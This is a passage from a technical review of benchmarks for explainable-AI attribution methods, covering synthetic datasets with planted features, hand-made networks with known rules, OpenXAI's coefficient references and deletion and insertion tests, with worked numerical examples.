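- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every picture, each added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the program treated them in the same way.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. The resulting 12 datasets each contain 40,000 pictures, 2,000 of which are kept for testing. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values. A network can therefore use pixels just outside a shape to estimate and subtract the noise inside it, which makes the outside pixels suppressors.

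Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They used the linear model only on the linear task. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until average accuracy passed 80%, and the final averages ranged from 85.8% to 100%. They then tested 16 explanation methods against four maps that don't depend on the model: random numbers, the picture itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors.

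These maps often matched the explanation methods and sometimes beat them. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every method on the moved-and-rotated and XOR tasks. One likely reason is that smoothed noise has few sharp edges, so the filter picks out the shape. Clark and colleagues advise some caution about the moved-and-rotated task, because they had to make the shapes very prominent before the models could learn it. Still, users would hope that explanation methods do better than an edge detector, which has no access to the model.

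No method was best throughout. Most scored lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as expected if they assign importance to suppressors. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task and best on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved. Explanation quality also differed greatly between the fully connected and convolutional networks on the moved-and-rotated task with smoothed noise, although the networks were 99.5% and 100% accurate, respectively.

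Besides the mass and top-k scores, XAI-TRIS uses a score based on the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to move the attribution, like a pile of sand, onto the mask. The score divides this work by the longest distance in the image and subtracts the result from 1, so near misses get partial credit. If a method draws a small tetromino perfectly but 20 pixels too far to the side, the score is 1 − 20/89 = 0.78, whereas the mass score is 0.

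The accuracy figures also suggest that the mask may leave out pixels the model uses. On the linear task with independent noise, the linear model reached 89.7% when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the mixture. With smoothed noise, it reached 100% at a weight of 0.02. The model did better with a weaker shape, which suggests that it was using neighbouring pixels to cancel the noise. If so, it uses some of the background that explanation methods highlight, and low scores on XAI-TRIS are weak evidence that the explanations are unfaithful.

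*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website for running such tests. A researcher downloads the training data and a trained model, then uploads the code of an explanation method. The platform runs the code on hidden test pictures and puts the scores on a leaderboard. Hiding the pictures and masks makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark, which CLEVR-XAI allowed. Besides tetrominoes, the planned datasets include brain scans of healthy adults with three to five artificial lesions, where the task is to tell regular lesions from irregular ones.

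### Birds with removable parts

A mask drawn by the data generator does not reflect what the network learned. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) instead derive the reference from the network's own responses. Their cartoon birds have five parts (beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings). To measure the beak's importance, they render the same picture without it and record how far the network's score for the bird's class falls.

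Testing a feature's importance by removing it is harder with ordinary photographs, because a grey patch over a beak is unlike anything in the training data. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by including birds with missing parts in its 50,000 training pictures. When such a bird fits several of the 50 classes, the training labels treat all of them as equally valid.

The benchmark has to convert heat maps, example-based explanations and other outputs into a common form before it can compare them. For a heat map, the importance of a part is the sum of the attribution within it. One test measures how well these sums correlate with the measured falls in score. Others keep or remove the parts that a method marks as important and check whether the prediction stays the same or changes. Hesse and colleagues ran the tests on 24 combinations of models and methods, and warn that comparing different kinds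 of explanation is never entirely fair, since there may be several reasonable ways to convert them.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (September 2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended part removal to other kinds of data. They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable classes. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from a central point, so a wing became a section of a curve. For tabular data, they used three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A number can't be removed the way a wing can, so they lowered each value by one step and recorded the change in the model's output.

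The study compared nine methods using a similarity score. The score scales the explanation and the reference so that each sums to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values for each part of the input. A perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
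| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient probably gets its near-perfect result in the table because the reference measures the change in output over a very small step, which is almost the same as a gradient. In the earlier model 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, now with a = 0.1 and b = c = 1, lowering each input by 0.01 changes the output by 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. After scaling, the reference is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is exactly the gradient. Integrated gradients with replacement values of 0 give 0.06, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.13, 0.65 and 0.22 after scaling. Their similarity to the reference is only 0.13 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.53, although they correctly divide up the total output. The table therefore measures how well methods describe the effect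 of a small change, although most of them were designed for something else.

On silhouettes, the ranking depends on the score. LIME has the lowest similarity but comes first, with 0.932, on a second score that measures how well a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. KernelSHAP gets 0.848, and the other four methods get between 0.500 and 0.573. A random map would get 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the way LIME and KernelSHAP were run. Both first divide the picture into segments, which separates the bird from the background, so they find the bird, although they give the wrong importance to its parts.

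KernelSHAP's result of 0.007 on time series also reflects its setup. It treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate input, whereas T-SHAP grouped them into longer stretches. The result is evidence against using KernelSHAP this way, but only weak evidence about Shapley values in general.

### What the review found

The February 2026 review covers sixteen benchmarks, including FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI but not XAI-TRIS. In twelve, the reference is the element whose presence decides the class. In three others, the makers fix the importance of each element in advance. Only FunnyBirds measures importance by removing parts. Twelve of the sixteen use a mask that marks each pixel as important or not.

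Only five of the sixteen benchmarks can be applied to a user's own pictures, and all five arrange real images in a fixed layout, as in a mosaic. The other eleven come with their own data. A hospital with an X-ray classifier could use them to learn how explanation methods perform on birds or geometric shapes, but the results might not carry over to X-rays.

Different benchmarks also rank different methods first. This is ironic, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, because researchers built these tests to settle disputes between explanation methods. The conflicting results must come partly from differences in the models, data and scores used. The team finds more agreement at the bottom, since some methods never come first, and takes this as a possible sign that those methods are unreliable. But 13 of the 32 methods appear in only one of the sixteen studies, so for many of them a lack of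 wins is very weak evidence.

### When the model learned something else

A planted reference is wrong if the model does not use the planted feature. This can easily happen in Decoy MNIST, one of the benchmarks in the review, which consists of handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch depends on the digit during training and is random at test time. The reference is the digit, but an ordinary network may well learn the shade instead. A method that highlights the patch then gets a low score, even though it correctly identifies what the network uses. The fault is easy to detect here because the network's accuracy drops on the test pictures.

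Accuracy does not reveal every such case. Suppose a network distinguishes T from L by computing 1 − 2t, where t is 1 if it detects a T and 0 otherwise, and outputs "L" when the result is positive. On a picture of an L, the result is 1 and comes entirely from the constant. The network classifies every picture correctly without detecting Ls, so a mask that marks the L marks something the network does not use.

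Faber and colleagues identified this problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), which examines tests of graph neural networks. These networks process nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a typical test, the makers attach a small pattern of nodes, called a motif, to a larger graph and use it as the reference. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the objections. A network that has to tell motif A from motif B may detect only B and answer "A" whenever B is absent, like the network above. It may also be poorly trained, or its architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif. In each case a faithful method fails the test. Faber and colleagues propose three replacement tasks, called infection, community and saturation, meant to avoid these problems.

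The makers of a benchmark control the data, so they can check for this problem by regenerating each test input without the planted feature and seeing whether the model's output changes. If erasing the L makes no difference, the mask is wrong for that picture, and the makers should leave the picture out. They can also keep the feature and change everything else. If the output changes, the model is using the background as well. FunnyBirds runs a check of this second kind by counting the background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5%. Either check can mislead if the altered inputs are unlike the training data, so the makers should include some of them in training, as FunnyBirds does with missing parts.

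Clark and colleagues, who made the EXACT platform, write that a model should ideally learn only the planted patterns, but that in practice models also use others, such as suppressors. They infer this from the explanations, which EXACT is supposed to test. Changing the background and watching the output would give independent evidence.

*GInX-Eval* checks whether a graph benchmark's reference is informative by removing links from the data, retraining the network and measuring how much its performance drops. This can expose a reference that carries little information about the label, but it cannot show that the original network used the reference, because the retrained network may have learned something different.

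### When the evidence is redundant

A model may also use only part of the planted feature because that part is enough. Many graph benchmarks plant a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) found that the house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. If a network relies only on the triangle, a method that returns the triangle's three nodes is correct but matches only three of the five nodes in the reference.

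Himmelhuber et al. propose using the most compact pattern that predicts the label well as the reference. This would remove unnecessary nodes, but when the square and the triangle each predict the label well, a network may use either. The compact reference could then contain the shape the network didn't use, which would make it as wrong as a reference containing the whole house.

Measuring the reference on the model does not solve the problem if the makers remove only one part at a time. FunnyBirds has nine tails and six pairs of wings, which make 54 combinations. With 50 classes drawn at random, about 40% should have a tail-wing combination that no other class shares. A network can identify such a bird without its beak, feet or eyes. For another bird, either the tail or the wings might be enough alone. As in the earlier "or" model, removing just one then changes nothing, so the reference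 gives both zero importance. A method that gives each half the credit gets a low score, even though removing both would change the prediction.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their single-removal test assumes the network handles each part separately, which need not be true. Another of their tests deals with redundancy better. It lists every set of parts that is enough to identify the class and compares the explanation with the set it matches best. Suppose tail and wings are one such set, and beak, feet and tail are another. A method that marks the beak and tail has found half of the first set and two thirds of the second, so it scores 2/3. Since a method could get full marks on this test by highlighting the whole bird, a separate test penalises marking irrelevant parts.

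A benchmark like FunnyBirds could also run the network on every combination of present and absent parts, since five parts have only 32 combinations. This would show which parts can replace one another. The benchmark's designers would still have to define how a list with one importance score per part should represent this, the same problem that the "or" model raised.

Some references are instead too easy to find. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that picking nodes or links at random can recover the reference in some existing graph benchmarks. *GraphFramEx* found that personalized PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based methods did better on tasks with a more complex graph structure. Personalized PageRank only ranks nodes by how often a random walk from a starting node reaches them, so its success, like the Laplace filter's on XAI-TRIS,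 shows that a method can score well without using the model.

### Masks without amounts

Even a correct mask does not show how much each part matters. Suppose 90% of a network's output comes from one planted object and 10% from another. A method that attributes 10% to the first and 90% to the second still gets a mass score of 1, because all of its attribution is inside the mask.

Three of the sixteen benchmarks in the review have reference explanations that give the sign or amount of each feature's contribution. Mamalakis and colleagues drew circles and squares and had a network classify which shape covered the larger area. For the answer "circle", pixels in circles should count in favour and pixels in squares against, so a method that gets the sign wrong scores lower. An earlier benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and two other colleagues generated the target from a formula that gives each kind of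 element a known weight. FunnyBirds gets the amounts by measuring them on the network.

A formula specifies exactly how much each input contributes to the result, but a trained network may reproduce the formula's results on the test data while weighting the inputs differently, particularly if some of them tend to occur together. The September 2026 framework therefore measured the contributions in the trained model. Its reference also remains valid when the model is inaccurate, which matters because the study's time-series classifier had an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of only 0.63. This approach avoids assuming that the model follows the formula, but it requires a choice of what counts as removal, and the table of results shows how much that choice can matter.

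### Whether toy data is enough

All these checks can succeed on data that looks nothing like the data people use explanation methods on. Planted shapes tend to be few, prominent and separate from their surroundings. A real tumour may be faint, have no clear edge and affect the tissue around it.

The evidence on how much realism matters is mixed. Hesse and colleagues tried adding real backgrounds and textured parts to their bird images, but kept the simpler pictures because the networks learned to ignore the additions and the results hardly changed. On XAI-TRIS, by contrast, changing the background from independent to smoothed noise lowered most methods' scores. The difference may be that the models could use the smoothed noise. If so, benchmark makers should worry less about whether a picture looks real than about whether its background is related to the planted feature as real backgrounds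 are.

The size of the planted features also matters. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* found that leading methods failed on graphs with large reference explanations. A benchmark that plants only small motifs would miss this failure.

Some benchmark makers now start from real data and look for cases where the reason for a label is already known. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) does this with molecules and reports shortcomings in existing methods for graph networks. Using real molecules addresses the complaint about toy data but makes it harder to check whether each model learned the known reason for a label. One can redraw a bird without its tail and train on the result, but removing a group of atoms from a molecule may leave something that could not exist.

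## Testing on models whose decision rule is known

Benchmark designers who plant a feature in the data have to check that the trained model uses it. They can avoid this check by using a model whose decision rule they can read. They run the explanation methods on the model and compare the results with its rule. The model can be a linear formula, a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a neural network with hand-set weights. Researchers who study the internal parts of networks do something similar when they compile short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

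Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants whose income is below 20,000 and whose debts are above 5,000. For an applicant with an income of 15,000 and debts of 8,000, the reference explanation consists of income and debts. If an explanation lists income and age, half of the features it lists are correct, and it includes half of the features in the reference. Its F1 score, which combines these two shares, is 0.5.

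Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, introduced SENECA, which generates transparent classifiers so that the reason for each decision is known by design. The reasons are known only for the generated classifier. The software package teex includes a version of SENECA that returns a dataset of inputs, labels and reference explanations, although according to its manual page, *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, the original purpose was to generate classifiers. If someone trains a neural network on this dataset and scores its explanations against the supplied references, they face the same problem as with planted data, because the network may have learned a different rule. Readers can detect this by checking which model the methods explained.

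Trees and rule lists have no gradients or layers, so a benchmark that uses only these models can compare LIME with SHAP but cannot test integrated gradients or Grad-CAM. A tree's decision path can also include features that don't affect the decision. If a tree splits on age first and then rejects applicants with incomes below 20,000 in both branches, age is on every path but changes no decision, so a reference explanation that lists every feature on the path would be wrong.

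### Coefficients and contributions

Even a linear model has no single reference explanation. Let

score = 2x1 + x2

and compare two applicants, with a replacement value of 0:

| Applicant | x1 | x2 | Coefficients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 0.2 and 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 0.5 |

For applicant A, x1 has the largest coefficient, but x2 makes the largest contribution to the score. Both rankings are correct. A coefficient measures how much the score would change if an input rose by one unit, while a contribution measures how much of the present score came from that input.

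The reference contributions also depend on the replacement value, as in the earlier linear example. The reference coefficients don't depend on that value, but they do depend on the units of the inputs. If x1 is an amount in thousands of euros, expressing it in euros cuts its coefficient from 2 to 0.002 without changing any prediction.

### OpenXAI and its reference

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used benchmark for tabular data. It has seven real datasets, on subjects such as credit, income and diabetes, and one synthetic dataset. Each comes with a trained neural network with two hidden layers and a trained logistic regression, which converts the output of a linear formula into a probability. The software runs six attribution methods, scores them for faithfulness, stability and fairness, and publishes the results on leaderboards.

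For the logistic regressions, the reference is the model's coefficients. These are some of the results on HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 credit records with 23 features:

| Method | Pairs of features in the right order | Share of top features found | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
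| LIME | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.603 | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Gradient × input | 0.599 | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| Random numbers | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.039 |

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, August 2026) criticised this use of coefficients. The coefficients are the same for every applicant, so the benchmark gives full marks to a method that returns one unchanging explanation. Gradient methods and LIME recover the coefficients because they approximate the model near the input. SHAP loses marks because it measures contributions instead. On a stricter score, which counts the top features placed in exactly the right position, SHAP got 0.029 and random numbers got 0.046. This difference probably does not mean that SHAP's explanations are less informative about the model than random numbers.

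The perfect score for integrated gradients supports the criticism. The standard method multiplies each average gradient by the change in the input, which on a linear model gives contributions. With replacement values of 0, it should rank features the same way as gradient × input, yet integrated gradients scored 1.000 and gradient × input scored 0.599. The version in OpenXAI almost certainly leaves out the multiplication, so someone who chooses the standard version for its leaderboard rank would be using a method that the leaderboard does not cover.

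Rawal and colleagues have an interest in criticizing these scores, because they were promoting their own method, Rule of Thumb, which behaves much like SHAP. They also overstate their case when they call the unchanging explanations undesirable in practice. If an applicant wants to know which small change would raise the score most, the coefficients give the right answer, and in a linear model that answer is the same for everyone. Variation also doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since random numbers vary too. These OpenXAI scores measure how well a method describes the effect of small changes.

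The criticism applies directly only to the comparison with coefficients. OpenXAI's prediction gap requires no reference explanation and also works on the neural networks. It alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the predicted probability changes. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did best on average across all datasets and models. A neural network's gradients differ between inputs, so these methods did not score well just because the metric rewards a constant explanation. The metric may still favour sensitivity over contributions. If it alters every feature by a similar amount, a linear model's prediction changes most when the features with the largest coefficients are altered, which would explain why the last column of the table has the same order as the others.

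The stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They distinguish between methods that tie on faithfulness. On the German Credit dataset, plain gradients scored −0.01 on a logarithmic scale where lower is better, while SmoothGrad scored 8.87 and LIME 9.59, close to the 12.84 for random numbers. But an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable, so these metrics do not resolve the criticism. The fairness metrics compare a method's scores for different groups, such as men and women, so any fault in those scores also affects the comparison.

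A reader can spot a reference that favours particular methods by computing it for two different inputs. If the reference is the same for both, methods that return contributions will score badly. A score of exactly 1.000 on real data is another warning sign, because it suggests that the method and the reference are the same formula.

### Unit tests for explanation methods

Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on OpenXAI's synthetic dataset will follow the planted reference, because the features are independent and cannot substitute for one another. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, object that this guarantees nothing about the imperfect models that training produces. They therefore pair each of their tabular datasets with a small neural network whose weights they set by hand. Each network shows one kind of behaviour, much as a software unit test checks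 one function.

The table gives the methods with the lowest and highest errors on these networks. The errors are not comparable between rows.

| Test | Behaviour of the network | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds up weighted inputs | 0.000, most methods | 0.005, LIME (lasso) |
| Conflict | One input cancels another | 0.055, Shapley sampling | 0.470, KernelSHAP |
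| Interaction | One input sets another's weight | 0.000, gradient methods | 0.128, KernelSHAP |
| Meaningful zero | The value 0 changes the output | 0.000, most methods | 11.899, gradient × input |
| Irrelevant inputs | Some inputs raise all classes equally | 0.000, most methods | 62.915, DeepLIFT |
| Shattered gradient | The gradient jumps but the output hardly changes | 0.825, Shapley sampling | 2.796, LIME (lasso) |
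| AND | True if all inputs are true | 0.000, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.355, KernelSHAP |
| OR | True if any input is true | 0.000, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 3.287, gradient × input |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on the replacement values and passes the difference back to the inputs. Lee and colleagues traced its large error to a fault in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. Captum applied a normalisation step when explaining probabilities, but DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended the step for explaining the raw scores from which probabilities are computed. When the team applied it to explanations of the raw scores instead, the error fell to zero. This fault would have been hard to find using a benchmark with a trained model, because the network might have been using the irrelevant inputs.

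KernelSHAP's results also seem to reflect how it was run. It estimates the same values as Shapley sampling, so its error of 0.470, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling, probably comes from poor estimation. The conflict test has 20 inputs and therefore about a million subsets of them.

The other errors depend partly on how Lee and colleagues derived the reference. In the simplest case, an input's attribution is the fall in output when that input is set to 0. When two inputs act together, the benchmark removes them one at a time, and the order matters. Suppose that in the conflict test, input x would add 2 to the output, but input c cancels this. The benchmark removes c first, which raises the output from 0 to 2, and then x, which lowers it to 0 again. The reference is therefore 2 for x and −2 for c. On the hand-made network, gradient methods give both inputs 0 and are marked wrong. If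 the benchmark removed x first, the output would stay at 0, so the reference would be 0 for both inputs and the gradient methods would be exactly right.

The benchmark uses the opposite order in the interaction test. Suppose x has a weight of 3 when c is 1, and 1 when c is 0. If x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6.

| Reference or method | x | c |
|---|---|---|
| Remove x first (used by the benchmark) | 6 | 0 |
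| Remove c first | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 2 |

The benchmark's reference gives c no credit, although setting c to 0 would cut the output from 6 to 2. Shapley values average the two orders, so they cannot match a reference that uses only one of them. So Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 on this test is not good evidence of a fault in the method.

The test of a meaningful zero has a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues use the example of a heart rate of 0, which matters a great deal to a prediction about a patient and so should get a non-zero attribution. But their published formula sets the input to 0 and measures the change. If the input is already 0, nothing changes, so the reference is 0. The test therefore seems to favor methods that give such inputs an attribution of 0, which is the mistake it was meant to expose.

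### Deriving a reference through the layers

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set the weights of a convolutional image classifier by hand. Its input images are three-by-three grids of small patterns. The early layers recognise the patterns, and the later layers combine them into classes, such as "pattern in one of these two places but not both". An "and" unit adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both inputs are 1. A "not" unit subtracts its input from 1.

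The reference attribution is computed backwards from the output. An "and" unit passes its full influence to both inputs, while an "or" unit divides its influence among the active inputs. Two active inputs therefore get 1 each from an "and" but 0.5 each from an "or". At the first layer, the procedure multiplies this influence by the weights and the pixel values. XAI-Units instead gives "and" and "or" the same reference when all inputs are true. The two benchmarks thus define the correct attribution differently, even though it is known exactly how both sets of networks work.

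Brandt and colleagues tested 14 methods. On their overall score, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes the sign of each attribution into account, integrated gradients got 0.94 and gradient × input 0.90. SmoothGrad followed with 0.67, and LIME came last with 0.41. The top two methods multiply gradients by pixel values, as the reference does. This overlap doesn't make their explanations wrong, but it weakens their lead as evidence that they are better.

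The specific failures are more informative than the ranking. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern, even when only the copy in one position affected the class. Guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) and SmoothGrad had a precision of about 0.7 on pixels that counted for a class, but only 0.44 and 0.47, respectively, on pixels that counted against it. When a picture belonged to a class because a pattern was missing, no method fully explained this. Here too, the right answer was sometimes unclear, because if the absent pattern could take either of two forms, it was ambiguous which missing pixels explained the classification. Brandt and colleagues left such cases out of the test.

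Their reference also exposed a weakness in the insertion test, which needs no reference. The test adds pixels back in order of claimed importance and measures how fast the model's output rises. RISE, which estimates importance by randomly masking the image, scored 0.94 and integrated gradients scored 0.92. Yet the top-k score against the reference was 0.2 for RISE and 1.0 for integrated gradients.

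A newer version of this work, *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), appeared at a conference in August 2026, ahead of its official publication date. It adds a hand-made vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others. Many current image systems are transformers, and a benchmark with only a convolutional network could not test methods on them. The four main failures *BEAM* lists already appear in the 2023 results: the imbalance between positive and negative pixels, the highlighting of irrelevant copies, wrong explanations of nonlinear rules and the neglect of missing features.

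### Hand-made and trained networks

A network that follows a known rule can be unlike any network that training would produce. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to get a reference for checking explanations. XAI-Units offers some evidence on how much this matters, because Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored the methods on those networks too.

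| Test and method | Error on hand-made network | Error on trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Conflict, Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Interaction, integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Interaction, Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |

On the hand-made networks, Shapley sampling clearly wins the conflict test and integrated gradients clearly wins the interaction test. On the trained networks, the two methods perform about equally on both tests. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-made conflict network is unusually hard for gradient methods because its few units switch off completely, which makes the gradient zero. A trained network probably spreads the same behaviour over many units, some of which stay active.

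Results on trained networks are also imperfect, because the reference describes the intended rule, which these networks follow only approximately. In the test of a meaningful zero, the trained networks' prediction error averaged 1.1, so a high attribution error may come from the network rather than the method. Readers should therefore look for results on both kinds of network, along with the trained network's accuracy. Failure only on the hand-made network may be due to an oddity of its construction, while failure only on the trained one may mean that the network did not learn the rule.

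## Scoring explanations by removing parts of the input

A bank checking explanations of its own credit model has real applications to test on, but no planted features or readable decision rule to compare the explanations against. The most common tests for this situation need no reference explanation, because they remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and record how the model's output changes. If the model relies on those inputs, its output should fall quickly.

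Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion, the standard versions for images, in *RISE*. They wanted a test that, unlike the pointing game, did not penalise an explanation for correctly highlighting the background.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the whole image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Sort the pixels by attribution, highest first.
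3. Change the next batch of pixels to the replacement value, run the model again and record the new probability. Repeat until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area means the output fell early, which counts as a good result. The insertion test starts with an image made only of replacement values and restores the original pixels, most important first. A large area counts as a good result in this test.

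For example, suppose the model is 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, all inputs equal 1, and removed inputs are replaced with 0. The output starts at 1 and falls to 0.4, 0.1 and 0 as a, b and c are removed in that order. The averages of the outputs before and after each removal are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so the total area is (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.333.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
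|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.333 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 0.667 |
| c, b, a | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.667 | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.333 |

The correct order scores best on both tests. Because this model is linear, the two areas in each row add up to 1, so insertion adds no information beyond deletion. With nonlinear models the two tests can rank orders differently, and many papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area. If both tests use the same replacement value, random orders average 0 on this difference, because the model then receives the same mixtures of original and replaced pixels in both. Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. With these replacements a random order can score well above 0, so the difference means little unless the paper also reports a random order's score.

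The shape of a heat map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. Insertion starts from a blank image, so the model benefits from seeing secondary details. The paper recommends deletion on the grounds that the altered images stay closer to the original. This is true of the early steps, but deletion also ends with a blank image. The recommendation also favors the paper's own method, which did best on deletion, while RISE did best on insertion.

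### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Researchers who work on language often score a chosen set of words instead of a whole ranking. Shanklin and colleagues give the two usual formulas, which come from a 2020 paper by Jay DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = score of the full text − score without the chosen words

sufficiency = score of the full text − score with only the chosen words

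High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, since sufficiency measures how much the model's output drops when it is given only the chosen words. In the three-input model, choosing a gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4, while choosing c gives 0.1 and 0.9. To score an attribution method, testers use its k highest-ranked words as the chosen words. A deletion curve amounts to comprehensiveness at every k, and an insertion curve amounts to sufficiency at every k, provided that the replacement values match.

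All these tests ignore the sizes of the attributions, apart from the order they imply. Attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 get the same deletion score as 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Infidelity checks the sizes too:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The tester predicts the change by multiplying each attribution by the amount subtracted from its input and adding up the results. Suppose the tester sets one input at a time to 0. The attributions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is 0. If a method doubles them, the errors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the infidelity is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.153, although the method still ranks the inputs correctly.

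Which explanation scores better can depend on how much of an input the tester removes. In the earlier model, the output was the smaller of p and 1, plus 0.2q. At p = 2, the plain gradient for p was 0 and the average gradient was 0.5. If the tester lowers p by 0.1, the output does not change, as the plain gradient predicts, while the average gradient predicts a fall of 0.05. If the tester lowers p to 0, the output falls by 1, as the average gradient predicts, while the plain gradient predicts no change.

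### The replacement value can reverse the result

Suppose the tester of the three-input model removes an input by replacing it with its average. The averages of *b* and *c* are 0, but the average of *a* is 1, the value it already has, so removing *a* doesn't change the model's output.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.833 |
| c, b, a | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.767 |
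| b, c, a | 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.700 |

The order b, c, a now scores better than a, b, c, reversing the earlier result, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. The order a, b, c ranks the inputs by what they contribute compared with 0, but the test now measures what they contribute compared with the average, for which b, c, a is correct. The same problem arises in a photograph of a black dog when the replacement colour is black, because replacing the dog's darkest pixels does not remove them.

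Every replacement value for images has a drawback. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the insertion test reveals an oval patch on a plain background, the network may classify it as a balloon because of its outline. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. They reject blur for the deletion test because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

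Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, measured how the colour used to replace deleted pixels affects rankings. They scored nine explanation methods and three maps made without the network on 2,000 photographs, using black, white and two kinds of random colour. They compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. For the test that deletes single pixels, some correlations between replacement colours were below 0.2. At 0.2, about 26 of the 66 possible pairs switch order. A version that deletes square patches gave much steadier rankings, with correlations above 0.85, so fewer than five pairs switched order.

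More recent results are less alarming, with two papers finding that the ranking of methods held when the replacement changed. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) scored nine methods, one of them in two versions, on an image transformer. For the predicted class, insertion minus deletion ranked all ten entries in the same order whether the replacement was black, average grey or blur. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared three methods under noise, black and blur and also found a stable order, although the lead of the paper's own method over RISE shrank from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur.

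Rankings are less reliable when methods have similar scores. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a paper on a newer type of image network, specified average colour in advance as its main replacement value. With that value, the paper's method beat its closest rival on both versions of the network, but with blur the lead did not hold on both versions. It seems that large gaps between methods usually remain when the replacement value changes, whereas a narrow lead under a single value is weak evidence that one method is better.

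### Inputs the model was never trained on

The most serious objection to removal tests is that they create out-of-distribution inputs. Blacking out thousands of scattered pixels produces an image unlike the ordinary photographs a network was trained on. The network's output may fall for that reason, even if the missing pixels carried no evidence for the class. An explanation that scatters its top-ranked pixels across the image would then get a good deletion score because removing them distorts the image.

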